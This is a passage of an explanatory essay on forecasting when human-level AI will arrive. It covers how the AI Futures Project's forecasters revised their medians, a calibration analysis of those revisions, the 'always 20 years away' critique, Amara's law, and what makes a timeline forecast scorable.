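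Forecasters can also use the ratio of actual to predicted pace so far to update a scenario's dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that at 65% of the pace of *AI 2027*, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August the AI Futures Project calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

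These dates depend on what goes into the average. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the authors' own estimate of how much AI sped up research was 17% of what they had predicted, while revenue was at 80%. Revenue later passed the prediction. The research speed-up, the weakest measure in February, was five months ahead of the scenario by November. Extrapolating from it early in 2026 would have given a date many years too late.

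### How the AI Futures authors changed their minds

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists its authors' past median forecasts for human-level AI, by which they mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The later rows of the table come from their quarterly updates and the reader's comment.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
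| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | Little changed |

In November 2026 they gave no single date for this milestone, but they put the probability of reaching it before 2028 at 35–65%, so the most confident of them now have a median in 2027.

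The forecasters moved their dates later in 2025 because progress seemed slower than they had feared. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives similar reasons for finding human-level AI before 2029 much less likely. Models had not reached an eight-hour task horizon at 50% success by the time it was published, which had earlier seemed plausible. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before that point. METR's November estimate contradicted this assumption.

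In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder about 18 months earlier, and roughly a third of that shift came from lowering the ability he thought it would need. He cut his estimate of the time it takes the task horizon to double from 5.5 months to four. He also decided, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, that the Automated Coder would need a horizon of one year at 80% success instead of three years. That threefold reduction equals 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace.

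In August the authors announced that their forecasts assumed AI would progress as fast as technically feasible. Some of them had already been assuming this, but their published notes had implied that they allowed for government intervention. The authors may therefore have been forecasting slightly different things before and after the announcement.

For the November update, simple extrapolations gave dates for the AI researcher from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. This agreement adds less support than it appears to, because the methods share much of the same recent evidence, including AI company employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them. Mowshowitz thought some people were overreacting, but also that they should have made many of these revisions months earlier.

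Lifland's adjustment to his own forecast shows how hard it is to correct a model by instinct. In April 2025 his model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he chose 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. In August 2026 he was glad he had chosen the later date, but three months later he expected the AI researcher, a more advanced milestone, in 2027.

A forecaster's revisions give some evidence of skill before the forecast resolves. Coherent forecasters can't expect their probability for a fixed deadline to rise or fall, because if they did, they would already have changed it. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that they are reacting too slowly. From 2021 to April 2025, Lifland's median went from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031, moving earlier five times in a row. If either direction were equally likely each time, five moves in the same direction would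 happen one time in 16. His later moves have gone both ways, which is a better sign.

A large revision isn't necessarily a mistake. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 23% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of 2027. Suppose his new figure is 65%, the top of the reported range. A well-calibrated forecaster can move from 23% to 65% as often as 35% of the time, because 0.35 × 0.65 is about 0.23. If such jumps were more frequent, the event would have to happen more than 23% of the time. The jump is therefore not especially suspicious, but his model's probability of less than 4% for the speed-up METR estimated is harder to excuse.

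### "Experts have always said 20 years"

Sceptics often say that human-level AI has been 20 years away for as long as anyone has been forecasting it. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. If they still can't in 2026, his signed timing error is more than +41 years and his pace ratio is below 20 ÷ 61, or 0.33. *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) studied 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common were 15 to 25 years ahead, and expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions.

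What should these misses do to a belief that human-level AI will come? Suppose two people in 1965 both gave it a 90% chance of ever arriving, with 1985 as their middle date if it did. One was precise, with a bell curve and a standard deviation of five years. The other had no idea of the speed and used the rule for an unknown rate. The update formula gives their later beliefs that it will ever come:

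| No arrival by | Precise forecaster | Spread-out forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 82% | 82% |
| 1995 | 17% | 78% |
| 2005 | 0.03% | 75% |
| 2026 | Almost 0 | 69% |

The misses refute the precise forecast but are only weak evidence against the general belief, though they do push back the expected date. In 2026, the forecaster who spread probability over many dates would expect to wait another 81 years, until 2107, if human-level AI comes at all. Someone who considered only how much time has passed should therefore expect a much later date than the panel's. Anyone who gives a date earlier than 2107 is relying on other evidence, such as measured task horizons, which nobody had in 1985.

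If forecasters would say "20 years" whatever the evidence, their forecasts carry no information, so we should ignore them and use our own estimate. This doesn't support the sceptics' stronger claim that today's forecasts must be wrong, and it gives no reason to think AI is far away. The complaint that forecasters always say "20 years" also fits the panel, whose medians were 24 and 21 years ahead, better than the AI Futures Project, whose date is one year away.

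If a forecast is always 20 years away, its predicted date moves one year later every year, but the dates in recent forecasts have mostly moved earlier. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier than in their survey a year before. Lifland's median was 39 years away in 2021 and nine years away in January 2026.

### Amara's law as a reason to wait

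Amara's law is about effects, which weakens the reply that a forecast of 2027 should be marked down because people always overestimate the short run. The law's best application to AI is also about effects. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. They argue that adoption can go no faster than organisations and institutions change, so the largest economic effects will take decades, as they did with electricity.

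AI has had little effect on the economy so far, which supports those who expected slow change there. But most forecasters have underestimated AI's capabilities. The three-hour task horizon came in half the time that most of the panel Todd joined had expected. Doubling the panel's expected wait to account for Amara's law would have tripled its error. The same rule would have improved Dario Amodei's forecast about AI-written code, if he meant all code. The right discount depends on the forecaster and the subject of the forecast.

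Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption also slows capability, because much of what workers know is unwritten and AI developers can learn it only by putting AI to use. This is a serious objection to forecasts of AI that meets the panel's definition, which requires beating professionals in every occupation. It is a much weaker objection to forecasts of AI that does AI research, because an AI company can use its own models on its own work without persuading customers or regulators. Research still needs computing power, though, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the growth of training compute to slow.

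The panel's forecasts are compatible with both positions. On average, experts gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the century" such as electricity, but the median expert gave about a 20% chance to the panel's version of human-level AI by 2039. They evidently expect AI well short of that level to have large effects. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since they count electricity as a normal technology. Among panel members who answered both times, the average rating of AI's impact on a ten-point scale rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

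### What a scorable forecast includes

Croxton (2026) reports in the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Any probability above zero fits that wording, so nobody could score it. A timeline forecast needs a named event, a threshold an outsider can check, and someone to decide whether AI has met it. The panel's definition meets these requirements best, although a vote may lag behind the event.

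An open forecast also needs a probability distribution over dates, including a probability for "never", as well as a closing date and any conditions. Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes no "substantial" slowdown, and that condition may soon matter. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that Anthropic has paused training of its next model and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, and that OpenAI has joined Anthropic's call for a slower pace. If the AI researcher doesn't arrive in 2027, people will argue about whether this slowdown was substantial. If it was, the forecast is void, neither right nor wrong.

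Forecasters can avoid that argument by defining a slowdown and giving its probability. Suppose the chance of arrival in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%, and a scorer can use that number whether or not a slowdown happens.

The forecaster should also choose milestones and say how missing them would change the forecast. For example, a forecaster might give a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, 60% by 2030 and 90% by 2100. They might also promise to halve the 2030 figure if the best task horizon at 80% success is still under 40 hours at the end of 2027. If the event hasn't happened by then but the horizon has reached 40 hours, the update formula gives a 43% chance by 2030 (0.30 ÷ 0.70) and an 86% chance by 2100 (0.60 ÷ 0.70). Readers can then check whether the forecaster's next published numbers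 are close to these.
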